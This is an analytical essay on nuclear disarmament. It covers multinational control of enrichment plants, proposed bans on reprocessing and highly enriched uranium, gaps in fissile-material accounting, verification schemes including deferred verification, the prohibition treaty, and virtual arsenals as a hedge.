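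The idea of international control returned in debates about abolition. Perkovich and Acton quote Marvin Miller and Jack Ruina, who claimed that strict international control of every plant able to make fissile material for weapons is "the only real control of breakout" in a world without nuclear weapons. Of the remedies discussed in this section, only this one would leave no government with a lawful plant of its own. But the claim is too strong, because a government might still build a secret plant or seize an international one on its territory.

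When Perkovich and Acton wrote, there were two multinational enrichment companies, Urenco (British, Dutch and German) and the French-led Eurodif. Perkovich and Acton thought Urenco, which they took to be a private firm, might be a useful model. Hore-Lacy pointed out that governments owned both companies. He added that such partnerships form for commercial reasons, and that putting every plant in the world under multinational control would be "a far different matter". Zaluar thought this was probably impossible, because states that already had plants would not accept multinational control of their own.

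Urenco is also the usual example of the risks of shared ownership. While working for one of its contractors, the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan stole blueprints, components and information about suppliers, which he used to build Pakistan's enrichment program. A consortium could divide up its knowledge so that no national group of workers understood the whole process, but it would still need senior managers who did.

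Hore-Lacy maintained that neither civilian enrichment nor civilian reprocessing had yet led to weapons, apart from some ambiguous plutonium cases in Britain, India and probably Russia. This may be fair as an account of nuclear material, but it leaves out Pakistan, where the civilian industry supplied the centrifuge designs.

Seizure is a simpler problem, because the plant would be on the host country's soil. Shared ownership would only make it more embarrassing, and perhaps more damaging, for the host government to send in troops. One answer is to put plants only in countries that everyone trusts. Hore-Lacy asked what harm could come of enrichment plants in Australia or Canada. Perkovich and Acton answered that governments change their minds, and that approving plants for those two would make it harder to refuse South Korea, Taiwan or Egypt. Host governments also have military needs. In June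 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to support the production of reactor fuel for defense purposes.

Perkovich and Acton test the case against national ownership of enrichment plants by asking whether India would dismantle its last warhead while Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories kept enriching uranium under Pakistani control, even with IAEA inspectors present. The laboratories' plant at Kahuta has a capacity of 30,000 to 45,000 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, it could enrich enough for one weapon in six to nine weeks.

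If a consortium with Indian shareholders and engineers took over the plant, the engineers would notice a diversion at once, and Pakistan would have trouble explaining it away. But the Pakistani army could expel the foreigners in an afternoon, and India would then have better evidence of the diversion but the same six to nine weeks as before.

Moving the plant to a third country would give India more time, because Pakistan would have to build another one in secret. Pakistan could reasonably ask India for the same concession. India has about 11 tonnes of separated plutonium from its power reactors, more than a thousand weapons' worth by the IAEA's measure, and it has decided not to open any of its reprocessing plants to IAEA inspection. Perkovich and Acton expected India to insist on keeping plutonium production under its own control. International ownership would reassure the two countries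 only if both gave up the plants on their own territory, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

### Proposals for outright bans

A stricter approach would ban the most dangerous activities for everyone. In *Nuclear Power, Disarmament and Technological Restraint*, Acton (2009) called for a debate on whether some technologies are too sensitive to deploy, whatever their economic benefits. The main candidates are reprocessing, highly enriched uranium and naval reactors.

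Perkovich and Acton considered reprocessing the hardest part of the fuel cycle to safeguard, and the plutonium it separates can be used in weapons without enrichment. Reprocessing was uneconomic when they wrote, and they expected no shortage of uranium for decades. But a large expansion of nuclear power could eventually deplete conventional uranium, and a ban on reprocessing might then increase the use of fossil fuels. They left open whether reprocessing should be banned.

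Japan would have the most to lose. Its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has been under construction since 1993, and the owner now plans to start it in 2027. At full capacity it would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so the plant would separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for a thousand weapons.

Hore-Lacy replied that plutonium from high burn-up fuel, which has released a lot of energy in the reactor, is "not much use for weapons anyway". He said Japan has no power reactor that could make plutonium better suited to weapons without conspicuously sacrificing output. He conceded in a note that the usefulness of reactor plutonium for weapons is contentious. In its accounting, the IAEA applies the same 8-kilogram threshold to ordinary reactor plutonium as to weapons-grade plutonium.

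Hore-Lacy also recommended a newer reprocessing method that never separates pure plutonium. Perkovich and Acton replied that South Korea's adoption of it would not come with a ban on the older method. They argued that it would make reprocessing look normal and give states that wanted to hedge an excuse to develop the older method.

Even a complete ban would apply only to future production, not to existing stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, reports in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, of which 430 tonnes were not available for weapons. Those 430 tonnes would make more than 50,000 weapons. The declared civilian part grew by five tonnes in a year, to 379 tonnes, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted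 to IAEA* (2026). International inspectors safeguard only about 146 tonnes of that plutonium, and various promises against military use cover the rest.

Governments have also become less interested in getting rid of plutonium. In May 2025 the United States ended its program to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and it has since offered almost 20 tonnes to private reactor companies. France has said it will use material from warheads it retired in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary.

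A ban on highly enriched uranium looks easier. Most research reactors can do without the material, and Hore-Lacy reported that only one completed since 1978 used it, at Garching in Germany. IPFM estimates that states without nuclear weapons hold about 4 of the world's 1,240 tonnes. Highly enriched uranium also suits a less advanced builder because it works in a simple gun-type bomb, whereas plutonium needs a complex implosion design.

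Submarines are difficult to convert from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium fuel. Perkovich and Acton thought it was possible, since France was already doing it. But low-enriched reactors are bigger and noisier, and the newest American and British submarines would no longer have reactor cores that last as long as the vessel. The United States keeps 84.7 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for its navy, enough for roughly 3,000 weapons if it is weapon-grade. Highly enriched uranium also has a new civilian use. Zhang (2026), who follows Chinese nuclear sites through satellite images, reported that China's first large breeder reactor runs on highly enriched uranium from Russia and that the second, which probably began trials in the fall of 2026, may do so as well.

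Banning naval reactors altogether would also close a gap in the safeguards system. Under Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses that its treaty does not forbid, which in practice means submarine fuel. No state had used the provision by 2008, though Canada had considered it.

Hore-Lacy called naval reactors a minor concern because only "weapon-capable states" had the technology. That reason is now out of date, since Australia and Brazil are set to become the first states without nuclear weapons to acquire nuclear-powered attack submarines, and Brazil, unlike Australia, enriches its own uranium. Zaluar thought specialists could solve the problem with seals and containment. That may still be right, but inspectors would have to get close to machinery that is among the most closely guarded equipment navies own.

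### Expansion since 2008

Forecasts of a nuclear revival have a poor record. Perkovich and Acton expected the industry to build at most ten reactors a year. Hore-Lacy called that figure "absurdly low" and suggested that the equivalent of seventy large reactors a year might be realistic, but construction has stayed much closer to ten. Mian, a Princeton physicist, doubted that an expansion was feasible at all.

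Governments are again trying to expand nuclear power. At the Dubai climate conference in December 2023, more than twenty pledged to work toward tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. China's current five-year plan calls for 110 gigawatts by 2030. Zhang estimates that each gigawatt needs about 130,000 SWU a year, so every additional 100 gigawatts would require enough enrichment capacity to produce uranium for 2,600 weapons a year.

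Enrichment companies are already expanding. China has finished the buildings for three large plants, each with an estimated capacity of 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year. IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists projects in Europe and the United States, including a new plant in Tennessee with a planned capacity of 7.4 million SWU a year. The Chinese plants and the largest projects on that list would together raise world capacity by about 30 percent, and nearly all of the growth would be in countries that already enrich uranium. One company also plans a plant in Kentucky that would separate uranium with lasers. Perkovich and Acton had been particularly worried about commercial laser enrichment because it might be easier to hide than centrifuges.

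Several new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235, below the threshold for highly enriched uranium. The American company Centrus has a $900 million government order and plans to make 12 tonnes a year. Urenco plans to make up to 27 tonnes a year at its British plant from 2031.

Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for a weapon. If Urenco's product is close to that level, a year's output would contain enough uranium-235 for about 200 weapons. A plant the size of Kahuta could finish enriching enough of this fuel for one weapon in about a week.

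## Verifying zero and deferred verification

Controls on enrichment and reprocessing address future production of fissile material. The nuclear-armed states already have large stocks, much of them made in plants that closed decades ago. A government that wanted to keep a few bombs after zero could leave them off the list it gave to inspectors, without producing anything new.

Checking the warheads on such a list is easier than finding unlisted ones. Fetter and Oelrich's *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes a declaration in which each state gives the location of every warhead but encrypts the entries, so that rivals cannot use it to plan an attack. The other parties choose 20 or 30 entries, the state decrypts them, and inspectors visit those locations. If a tenth of the entries were false, the chance that 30 random checks would find no false entries is 0.9 to the power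 of 30, or about 4 percent. If only one entry in a hundred were false, the chance would be 74 percent. Sampling therefore catches large frauds but usually misses small ones, and it cannot detect a warhead that the state never listed.

To find an unlisted warhead from records, inspectors have to compare the declared stock with everything the state ever produced, minus what it used up or disposed of. The error in that estimate depends on how much the state once made, so it does not shrink as the arsenal does. If 100 Russian warheads were unaccounted for, other governments would have little reason to care while Russia has 5,420, but at zero those 100 might be the only nuclear weapons in the world.

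### Gaps in the accounts

The United States has published unusually detailed accounts of its plutonium production, but they do not balance. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the government made or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium in those years. After subtracting what it had exploded, discarded, transferred or lost to decay, it should have had about 97.8 tonnes left, but it had 95.4. The missing 2.4 tonnes, called an inventory difference, would be enough for 300 weapons at 8 kilograms each. In the 1996 edition the difference was 2.8 tonnes, enough for 350 weapons.

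The accounts show no sign that anyone stole or hid this plutonium. The department thinks much of it went into waste that nobody measured properly, and attributes 0.8 tonnes to shipments in the 1950s and 1960s from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made weapon cores, to Idaho. But estimates of the waste have changed. The official figure rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes between the two editions, mostly because of new disposal, though more than a tonne of the increase came from correcting old estimates. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* put the amount discarded by 2009 at about 12.7 tonnes. If the institute is right, the waste more than accounts for the missing plutonium, and the country must have made more than its records show.

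Uranium accounting is no more exact. The government's companion account, *Highly Enriched Uranium*, raised the figure for total American production from 994 to 1,045.4 tonnes. Even if the extra 51 tonnes averaged only 50 percent uranium-235, they would be enough for a thousand weapons. Officials were correcting the total, and no uranium had gone missing. They also changed the cumulative gap at K-25, an enrichment plant in Tennessee, from minus 43 kilograms of uranium-235 to plus 113, because the earlier figure covered a single year. The government finished the account in 2001 and released it in 2006, after five years of freedom-of-information appeals.

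Published estimates put the total unaccounted-for material from American weapons production at nearly six tonnes. About three tonnes of this is uranium, enough for some 120 weapons, and the rest is plutonium. Together they would be enough for more than 400 weapons, nearly twice the present British arsenal.

Fetter and Oelrich reach a similar number by a different method. They think inspectors could realistically confirm a state's declared stock to within about 5 percent. They assume that a government that had destroyed or forged its records would feel safe hiding a fifth of that margin, or 1 percent of its total. They apply this rule to military stock estimates published in 2005.

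| State | Material, in weapons' worth | What it might hide, in weapons' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 60,000 | 600 |
| United States | 40,000 | 400 |
| France | 2,000 | 20 |
| China | 1,000 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 1,000 | 10 |
| India | 70 | 1 |
| Israel | 70 | 1 |
| Pakistan | 50 | 1 |
| North Korea | 5 | 0 |

The one-fifth figure is a guess about how bold a cheating government would be. If Russia were willing to use half the margin, it could keep enough material for 1,500 weapons. The table also leaves out civilian plutonium, which matters for India. Fetter and Oelrich say India could not hide a significant stock, but 1 percent of its 11 tonnes of power-reactor plutonium would be enough for about 14 more weapons.

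### Schelling's freezer

Schelling wrote that he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or at the bottom of a well to evade radiation detectors. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could make success in hiding it at all questionable. He expected that even a "responsible" government would make sure it had fissile material available for a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

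Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part I*, accepted the point about size but not the conclusion. Only the nine states that already have uninspected material could cheat in this way, and he thought inspectors would almost certainly catch most of them, because their stocks are small enough to reconstruct. The exceptions were the United States and Russia, each of which he thought could keep at least several dozen bombs' worth of material if disarmament happened tomorrow.

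Fetter and Oelrich doubt that a small hidden stockpile would matter. A government cannot threaten anyone with a secret weapon without revealing it, and it would then need dozens more to hold off reprisals and stop others from rearming. They therefore set the threshold for a "militarily significant" violation at several dozen to a hundred deliverable weapons. They cite 51 crises since 1945 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed side was dissatisfied with the outcome in 12 of them, and they find only one success for that side, over Berlin in 1948, that conventional superiority does not explain. This is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because the count omits crises that nuclear weapons prevented, and none of the 51 took place in a world where every other state had disarmed. Even if they are right about the threshold, Russia and the United States could each hide several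 times that amount, according to their own table.

Verification would start with records. A state would declare its current warheads and how many of each type it had built and dismantled every year since its first test. Inspectors would check that the numbers were consistent, that the age of the paper and ink matched the documents' dates, and that the history agreed with foreign satellite photographs from the time. A government considering forgery would not know which photographs its rivals had kept. When South Africa gave up its six bombs, its original operating records and interviews with its staff did much to convince inspectors that its account was complete.

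Inspectors can also estimate how much plutonium a reactor made by measuring impurities in its graphite core, with an error as small as 2 percent. An error of that size would hardly matter for a program as small as South Africa's. But for the 103.4 tonnes that American reactors produced, it would be about two tonnes, enough for about 260 weapons and almost as large as the gap inspectors would be trying to explain.

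Fetter and Oelrich agree with Schelling that people are the surest source of information. They suggest making possession of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity, offering informants large rewards and immunity, and letting inspectors interview weapons workers in private and escort them out of the country if they report something. Perkovich and Acton also include monitoring by civil society in their chapter on verification. The secretive governments of Iran, Iraq, Israel and North Korea have all had leaks or defections. But leaks can come late. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, published what he knew about Israel's program in 1986, roughly two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first weapon. Hiding a store of old fissile metal would also take far fewer people than a program like Israel's, so there would be fewer potential informants.

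Because modern warheads need regular maintenance, Fetter and Oelrich expect confidence that none are hidden to rise after 10 to 20 years without signs of any. They expect it to become high only after several decades, when today's weapon scientists are gone. The passage of time gives less assurance about plutonium, which needs no maintenance. Years without a discovery are good evidence only if a hidden stock would probably have been discovered in that time, and the deaths of the last weapon scientists would remove the people most likely to reveal one.

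Bollfrass thought the best remedy was to declare warheads early. He quoted a 1996 paper in which Fetter argued that a government with thousands of warheads and no immediate duty to disarm has little reason to lie about them. Its declaration would be more credible than one it made when it had only a hundred left, and inspectors would have years to test it. Washington and Moscow have since become less open about their arsenals. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range forces, and stopped supplying the data that the treaty required. The United States withheld its own data in response that year, and the treaty expired in 2026.

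### Deferred verification

Under the usual plan for verified disarmament, inspectors follow each warhead from its bunker to the room where technicians take it apart. There they must confirm that it is real, since a state could otherwise hand over dummies and keep its warheads. They could measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal its design. Engineers have therefore worked on information barriers, computers that take the measurements and show the inspectors only a yes or a no. Both governments would have to trust the same machine, but Fetter and Oelrich consider the method feasible and point to a system that Americans developed to check plutonium cores at a storage site in Russia.

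Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, wanted to do without that step. In *Deferred Verification*, Podvig (2018) considers it well recognized that nuclear-armed states will never give inspectors access to material in deployed warheads, warhead components or any other classified form. *Deferred Verification* (Podvig and Rodgers, 2017) works out his alternative for a treaty to end the production of fissile material.

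1. The state divides its territory into a closed segment, which contains the weapons complex, and an open segment, which is everything else. It declares exactly how much fissile material is in the closed segment.
2. Inspectors stay out of the closed segment. In the open segment they check the declared material and look for anything undeclared, using ordinary safeguards methods.
3. The state takes its weapons apart in private. As it disarms, it converts the material into forms that no longer reveal anything about a weapon and passes it to inspectors, who measure it and subtract it from the declared total.
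4. When the state has emptied the closed segment, the deliveries have to add up to the amount it declared at the start. Its weapons sites can then join the open segment, where inspectors can confirm that nothing remains.

Verification is "deferred" because inspectors cannot finish checking the closed total until the last step. In *Deferred Verification*, a Princeton study, Glaser and Patton (2018) stress that the state must know this total very accurately. It can do so because much of the material in the closed segment is in weapons and finished parts, which it can count one by one. Most of the uncertainty, from sources such as old waste and poorly recorded production, is in the open segment, where inspectors are free to investigate.

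Suppose a state has 101 tonnes in its weapons complex and declares 100. If it delivers 100, the remaining tonne will still be in the complex when inspectors arrive, unless the state has moved it into territory they are allowed to search. If the state moved the tonne out before making the declaration, the deliveries will match the declaration. Inspectors would then have to find the tonne itself or work out that the state once produced more than it admitted. If estimates of past production had a 2 percent error, one missing tonne in a hundred would fall within it. The scheme removes the need to inspect warheads, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about past production.

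It does have the advantage Fetter wanted. The state must commit to a legally binding number while it still has a large arsenal and little reason to lie, and must then stand by that number for as long as disarmament takes.

Disposal could take a very long time. In the 15 years to 2009, the United States permanently disposed of 3.8 tonnes of the plutonium it had declared surplus. At that rate, disposing of its 95.4 tonnes would take about 375 years. Uranium disposal is faster. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from weapons into American reactor fuel in 20 years. Until the last material was delivered, outsiders could not confirm a state's claim to have dismantled its final warhead. Deferred verification is therefore better suited to cutting arsenals from thousands of weapons to a few hundred than to establishing zero, unless governments can speed up disposal or are willing to trust a declaration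 for a generation.

### The prohibition treaty

Governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations on July 7, 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. The treaty divided people who wanted abolition. Articles 2 to 4 set out how a state that has had nuclear weapons could join, but leave most of the verification to later decisions.

Article 2 gives each new party 30 days to declare whether it has nuclear weapons, whether it ever had them and eliminated them, and whether another state keeps any on its territory. Under one of the two routes in Article 4, a state such as Britain could dismantle its arsenal on its own and join afterwards. It would then have to cooperate with an international authority, which would verify that the program had been irreversibly eliminated. South Africa did much the same in the early 1990s, when it dismantled its bombs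 in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and only later let inspectors reconstruct what it had done.

Alternatively, Britain could join while still armed. It would have to take its warheads off operational status immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan with dates for destroying them and closing or converting its weapons plants. The treaty left the final deadline to the first meeting of the parties, who gathered in Vienna in June 2022 and set it at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. They also gave states that host another country's weapons 90 days to have them removed.

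Both routes depend on a "competent international authority", which the parties have yet to designate. If a nuclear-armed state joined before they designated one, the UN secretary-general would have to call a special meeting to decide what to do. Staffing the authority would also be awkward, because Fetter and Oelrich would draw technical inspectors from the nuclear-armed states and a few trusted others to avoid spreading knowledge of weapon design, but no nuclear-armed state belongs to the treaty. Podvig's scheme would make staffing easier because inspectors would never handle a warhead.

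The safeguards standard is the treaty's most disputed technical provision. A state that has given up nuclear weapons must accept an agreement that gives credible assurance that it has not diverted declared material and has no undeclared material or activities. Under Article 3, other states need only keep the safeguards they had when they joined or, if they had none, accept the IAEA's standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s. They do not have to accept the Additional Protocol, the 1997 agreement that gives inspectors wider powers to look for secret sites. Brazil, which enriches uranium and has refused the protocol, signed the treaty in 2017.

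The lower standard is hard to defend for a world at zero, where a country that had never had the bomb could be the first to build one. Perkovich and Acton had argued that abolition would require stricter inspection of every country with nuclear industry, and Perkovich later judged the prohibition treaty inadequate.

The treaty's defenders saw it as a framework to which states could add stricter rules as they joined. During the negotiations, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) recommended a simple obligation that recognized existing commitments, and noted that more stringent verification might be necessary as nuclear-armed states joined. They also suggested that parties accept the most stringent measures available as soon as possible. The final text adopted the simple obligation but made stronger safeguards optional for states without weapons. Philippe and Mian (2022), in *The TPNW and nuclear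 disarmament verification*, nevertheless describe the treaty as a major shift in how states organize responsibility for eliminating the weapons. Leaving the details open makes sense because no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, but it also means that a nuclear-armed government considering joining cannot find out in advance who would inspect it, or how.

The parties held their first Review Conference in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and 46 other countries sent observers. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reported that the final document was meant to be an action plan for the next five years.

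Delegates stressed the need to advance a mechanism for verifying disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, and PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari* mentions discussions of its technical aspects. WPXI and PeaceLink describe decisions about the victims of nuclear testing. The parties approved a program to match affected communities with offers of help but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. Neither account mentions a decision on verification or the naming of an authority.

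## Hedging: virtual arsenals and weapons laboratories kept in reserve

Inspectors can make it unlikely that a state has hidden weapons, but they cannot rule it out. A government that disarmed despite that uncertainty would want some way to respond if a hidden weapon turned up, and the obvious one is to keep the ability to rebuild its own weapons. Perkovich and Acton think some hedging is inevitable, but their definition of hedging includes even the know-how that remains after a state has razed its weapons complex.

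In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) uses "Tier One" for a deliberate policy of staying ready to produce weapons and "Tier Two" for the latent capacity a state cannot help having. Ford had been the Bush administration's special representative for nuclear nonproliferation.

Latent capacity can bring unplanned benefits. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government. Foreign minister Taro Aso then said that Japan was "absolutely not considering" a need for nuclear weapons, citing her assurance. Ford calls this "proto-deterrence", arguing that Washington was more attentive to its promise because it knew that Japan could build a bomb. It is unclear from this episode whether any Japanese official kept the capacity for that purpose.

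Hedging is easier to recognize when a state keeps things that have no civilian use, such as a team of warhead designers or a stock of weapon parts. Perkovich and Acton distinguish a virtual arsenal, which has the fissile material, trained workers and production plants ready to make weapons within weeks, from a "surge capability", a smaller base that would need months.

### Weaponless deterrence

The idea that potential weapons could replace real ones is as old as the plans for abolition. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants of 1946 knew that their proposed international agency could not defend its plants against the countries that hosted them, so they wanted to spread the plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs.

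Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, developed the argument in *The Abolition* (1984). He sought a way to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government, which he thought hardly anyone wanted. As Ford sets out his reasoning, nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons, so if one state cheated and armed itself, the states it threatened could do the same, and the balance of terror would return. A would-be cheater could foresee this and would have little to gain. Schell called the result "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." The abolition treaty would permit preparations for rearmament and set the state of readiness that each party could maintain.

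Reviewers who shared Schell's hopes for disarmament complained that he had kept too much of the old system. McFarlane (1984), reviewing the book for a peace paper, objected that the plan continued a policy of deterrence. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Schell's answer "all but negates the noble sentiments" of his earlier work. Schell had conceded part of this, claiming only that his scheme would greatly mitigate the terrors of deterrence.

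Michael Mazarr, an American strategist, took up the idea in a 1995 article and a book two years later. He proposed that nuclear powers partly dismantle their forces, for example by taking the warheads off the missiles, while remaining able to rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Removing the warheads would not be enough to reach nuclear zero, because a stored warhead is still an assembled weapon. The states would also have to take the warheads apart.

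The American government gave the idea cautious support in a 2007 speech in Nagasaki. In *Disarmament and Non-Nuclear Stability in Tomorrow's World*, Ford (2007) argued that abolitionists relied too heavily on the Security Council. Governments harmonious enough to act together quickly against any cheater, he said, would probably have less need to act at all. He argued that a ban therefore needed some protection that did not depend on consensus. He suggested that a would-be violator might hold back if it expected to face "countervailing arsenals" soon after breaking the rules, and that nuclear powers could eventually rely entirely on productive capacity for the insurance that spare warheads now provide.

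Perkovich and Acton quote Ford as saying that the ability to rebuild "would need to be a part of deterring" breakout, but in the speech he raised this as a "possibility" and offered it as "food for thought". He also warned that not every country could safely keep this ability, just as not every country could safely have its own enrichment plants. The obvious candidates to keep it are therefore the former nuclear powers.

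### What a virtual arsenal would deter

The case for virtual arsenals depends heavily on speed. Suppose a violator has its first weapon two weeks after other governments discover the breach, and twenty weapons after three months. A rival with a virtual arsenal that takes three weeks to assemble would face one week in which only the violator was armed. A rival with a surge capability that takes six months would face five and a half months, by the end of which the violator would have more than twenty weapons. The rival would also have to keep its plants intact throughout.

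The speed of rearmament also matters to countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own because the United States has promised to defend them with American ones. Perkovich and Acton think that virtual arsenals ready at short notice might keep such countries from building their own weapons, but they doubt that a surge capability would. According to Ford, Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz thought former nuclear powers could protect their allies this way, though they were not sure that a world without the weapons would be stable. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was certain that such protection would fail. He argued that people had doubted America's promises even when it had thousands of warheads, so a promise based on factories would "find no credit abroad". He also rejected Schell's slogan because he thought only the products of factories can deter.

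Waltz added that even a fast virtual arsenal might fail if an aggressor seized a city or a strip of territory, and held it, before its victim had rebuilt any weapons. The victim would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over something it had already lost. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they had a similar worry, that an enemy might plan a war short enough to end before its opponent could finish rebuilding. The laboratories have a stake in the question, but the problem is real, and it makes quick rebuilding a better response to a secret bomb than to a surprise invasion.

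Ford himself became less hopeful. In *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, Ford (2011) told an audience at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, that the theory rests on a premise popular among disarmers, that nuclear weapons are useful only for deterring other nuclear weapons. If that were true, nobody would want to break out of a world at zero. Anyone who worries about breakout must therefore think that some states want the bomb for other reasons, and the prospect of rebuilt arsenals might not deter those states. A country that feared a neighbor's much larger army might accept a return to nuclear deterrence, because it would otherwise face that army without the bomb. A regional bully might also accept it if the states that rebuilt were thousands of miles away.

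This objection is stronger than Waltz's remark about factories, though a cheater hoping for a lasting monopoly would still have good reason to fear rebuilt arsenals.

Ford also acknowledged that his argument about the Security Council could apply to virtual arsenals. If governments would accept abolition only after a transformation in world politics, that transformation might leave them without a need to hedge. He still thought the ability to rebuild could help persuade nuclear powers to make further cuts, even if it could not get them to zero.

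### Inspection and vulnerability

Weaponless deterrence works only if an enemy cannot destroy the means of rebuilding. Schell proposed to disperse the production plants if rearmament began. But he also wanted intrusive inspections to ensure that the plants were not already making weapons, and Perkovich and Acton point out that those inspections would reveal where the plants were. An enemy could then strike before dispersal started. Mazarr conceded that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly", and he was not sure anyone could resolve the conflict.

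A state that took its submarine-launched weapons apart would lose much of the protection that submarines provide. To stop a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to find and destroy the submarine, which is very hard. If the warhead is in pieces in one place, the missile is in storage in another and the submarine is laid up at a pier, the enemy can prevent a launch by breaking any link between them, so the state has to protect every link. Ford lists the reassembly of the warhead, the missile's return to service, the loading, the port and the voyage to the patrol area.

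Deep tunnels might protect the individual parts. Ford doubted this would be enough, because the parts could survive in separate caverns with no way to bring them together. Missile defenses could also help if the states that kept the rules had them. A violator with missile defenses, however, could more easily strike first and then intercept the few weapons its victim managed to rebuild.

The war of June 2025 is a recent example, although Iran was not a disarmed nuclear power and was not keeping a permitted reserve. The attacks wrecked the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, while the new one at Isfahan, which they had never visited, may have survived. This gives any government with a reserve of its own a reason to show inspectors less of it.

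Some of the conflict might be avoidable. A state could encrypt its list of storage sites, as Fetter and Oelrich suggest for warheads, and move its stocks after each inspection, as long as inspectors could still account for them. This might work for fissile cores in containers, but a plant that shapes plutonium, the part of a virtual arsenal that takes longest to replace, is also the hardest to hide, because it is a large building that foreign satellites would probably have watched for decades.

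### Crises, accidents and privilege

A government with a virtual arsenal would have a new way to show resolve in a crisis: starting to rebuild its weapons. Perkovich and Acton worry that it would do so and that its rival, or the rival's protector, would do the same. This possibility led Quinlan to conclude that a few states with modest arsenals, kept in the background of their politics, would make for a more stable world in the long run than virtual arsenals alone. The danger of such a race to rearm is the main argument for small arsenals over zero.

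Assembling and delivering nuclear weapons takes skills that decay without practice, so a credible reserve would need regular drills. Inspectors would have to distinguish a drill from the start of real rearmament, and a drill during a dispute might alarm a rival that could not tell the difference. Without drills, however, accidents would be more likely. In 2007 an American bomber flew for several hours with nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody aboard knew it was carrying, and the Air Force's investigation traced the error to a loss of attention to nuclear work since 1991. Ford asks how many more mistakes to expect from crews who rush to rearm decades after anyone last handled a live weapon.

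Perkovich and Acton note that many states that never had the bomb want disarmament in order to limit what the United States, Russia or China can do to weaker countries. A virtual arsenal would be meant to preserve some of the deterrent value of the old one, so these states would probably see it as the old privilege in a new form. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, accepted virtual arsenals at most as a stage on the way to a fuller zero. He expected a permanent reserve to create a class of "arsenal-keepers" with an interest in never closing it.

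Zaluar was less troubled by the inequality. He argued that every advanced industrial country could in theory build a nuclear weapon, so virtual arsenals already exist in many states without the bomb. He thought the former nuclear powers' advantage was smaller than Perkovich and Acton supposed, because a weapon like those used in 1945 is old technology that Pakistan and North Korea have mastered. This is a reasonable argument about how soon a state could make its first bomb, but the former nuclear powers would have a much larger advantage in producing fifty deliverable warheads, which matters more in a contest between major powers.

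### Weapons laboratories

The United States already keeps a reserve of this kind alongside its arsenal. It last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have maintained the existing warheads without nuclear tests, under a program called stockpile stewardship. Staff take sample warheads apart to look for signs of aging, replace parts, and use experiments and computer simulations to judge whether the weapons would still work. At zero there would be no warheads to maintain, but people with these skills could tell a government, without a nuclear test, whether a rebuilt weapon was likely to work.

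American policy has tied cuts in warheads to this capacity since the 1990s. The Clinton administration's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review adopted a strategy of "lead and hedge", under which the United States would lead in reductions but store many of the warheads it took off missiles and bombers, in case relations with Russia worsened. The Bush administration wanted to replace part of that store with a "responsive infrastructure", meaning laboratories and factories that could produce new weapons if a threat emerged or a warhead type developed a fault. According to Ford, a smaller and more modern complex would let the government feel secure with fewer spare warheads. The Obama administration made a similar argument in its 2010 review.

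SIPRI estimates that more than half of the warheads in the American military stockpile are not deployed. Some of these are ordinary spares, but the reserve is still large, and the United States remains far from a hedge made up only of factories and people.

Russia hedges by continually remanufacturing its warheads, while the United States builds a type once and then maintains it for decades. As a result, according to a 2010 conference paper by Acton and two colleagues that Ford cites, Russia can probably make far more plutonium cores a year than the United States. If both countries went to zero tomorrow and kept their current capabilities, Russia could probably rebuild a large arsenal sooner. Ford thought equal rebuilding speeds would be close to impossible to negotiate, because they depend on secret warhead designs and on how each country's armed forces operate.

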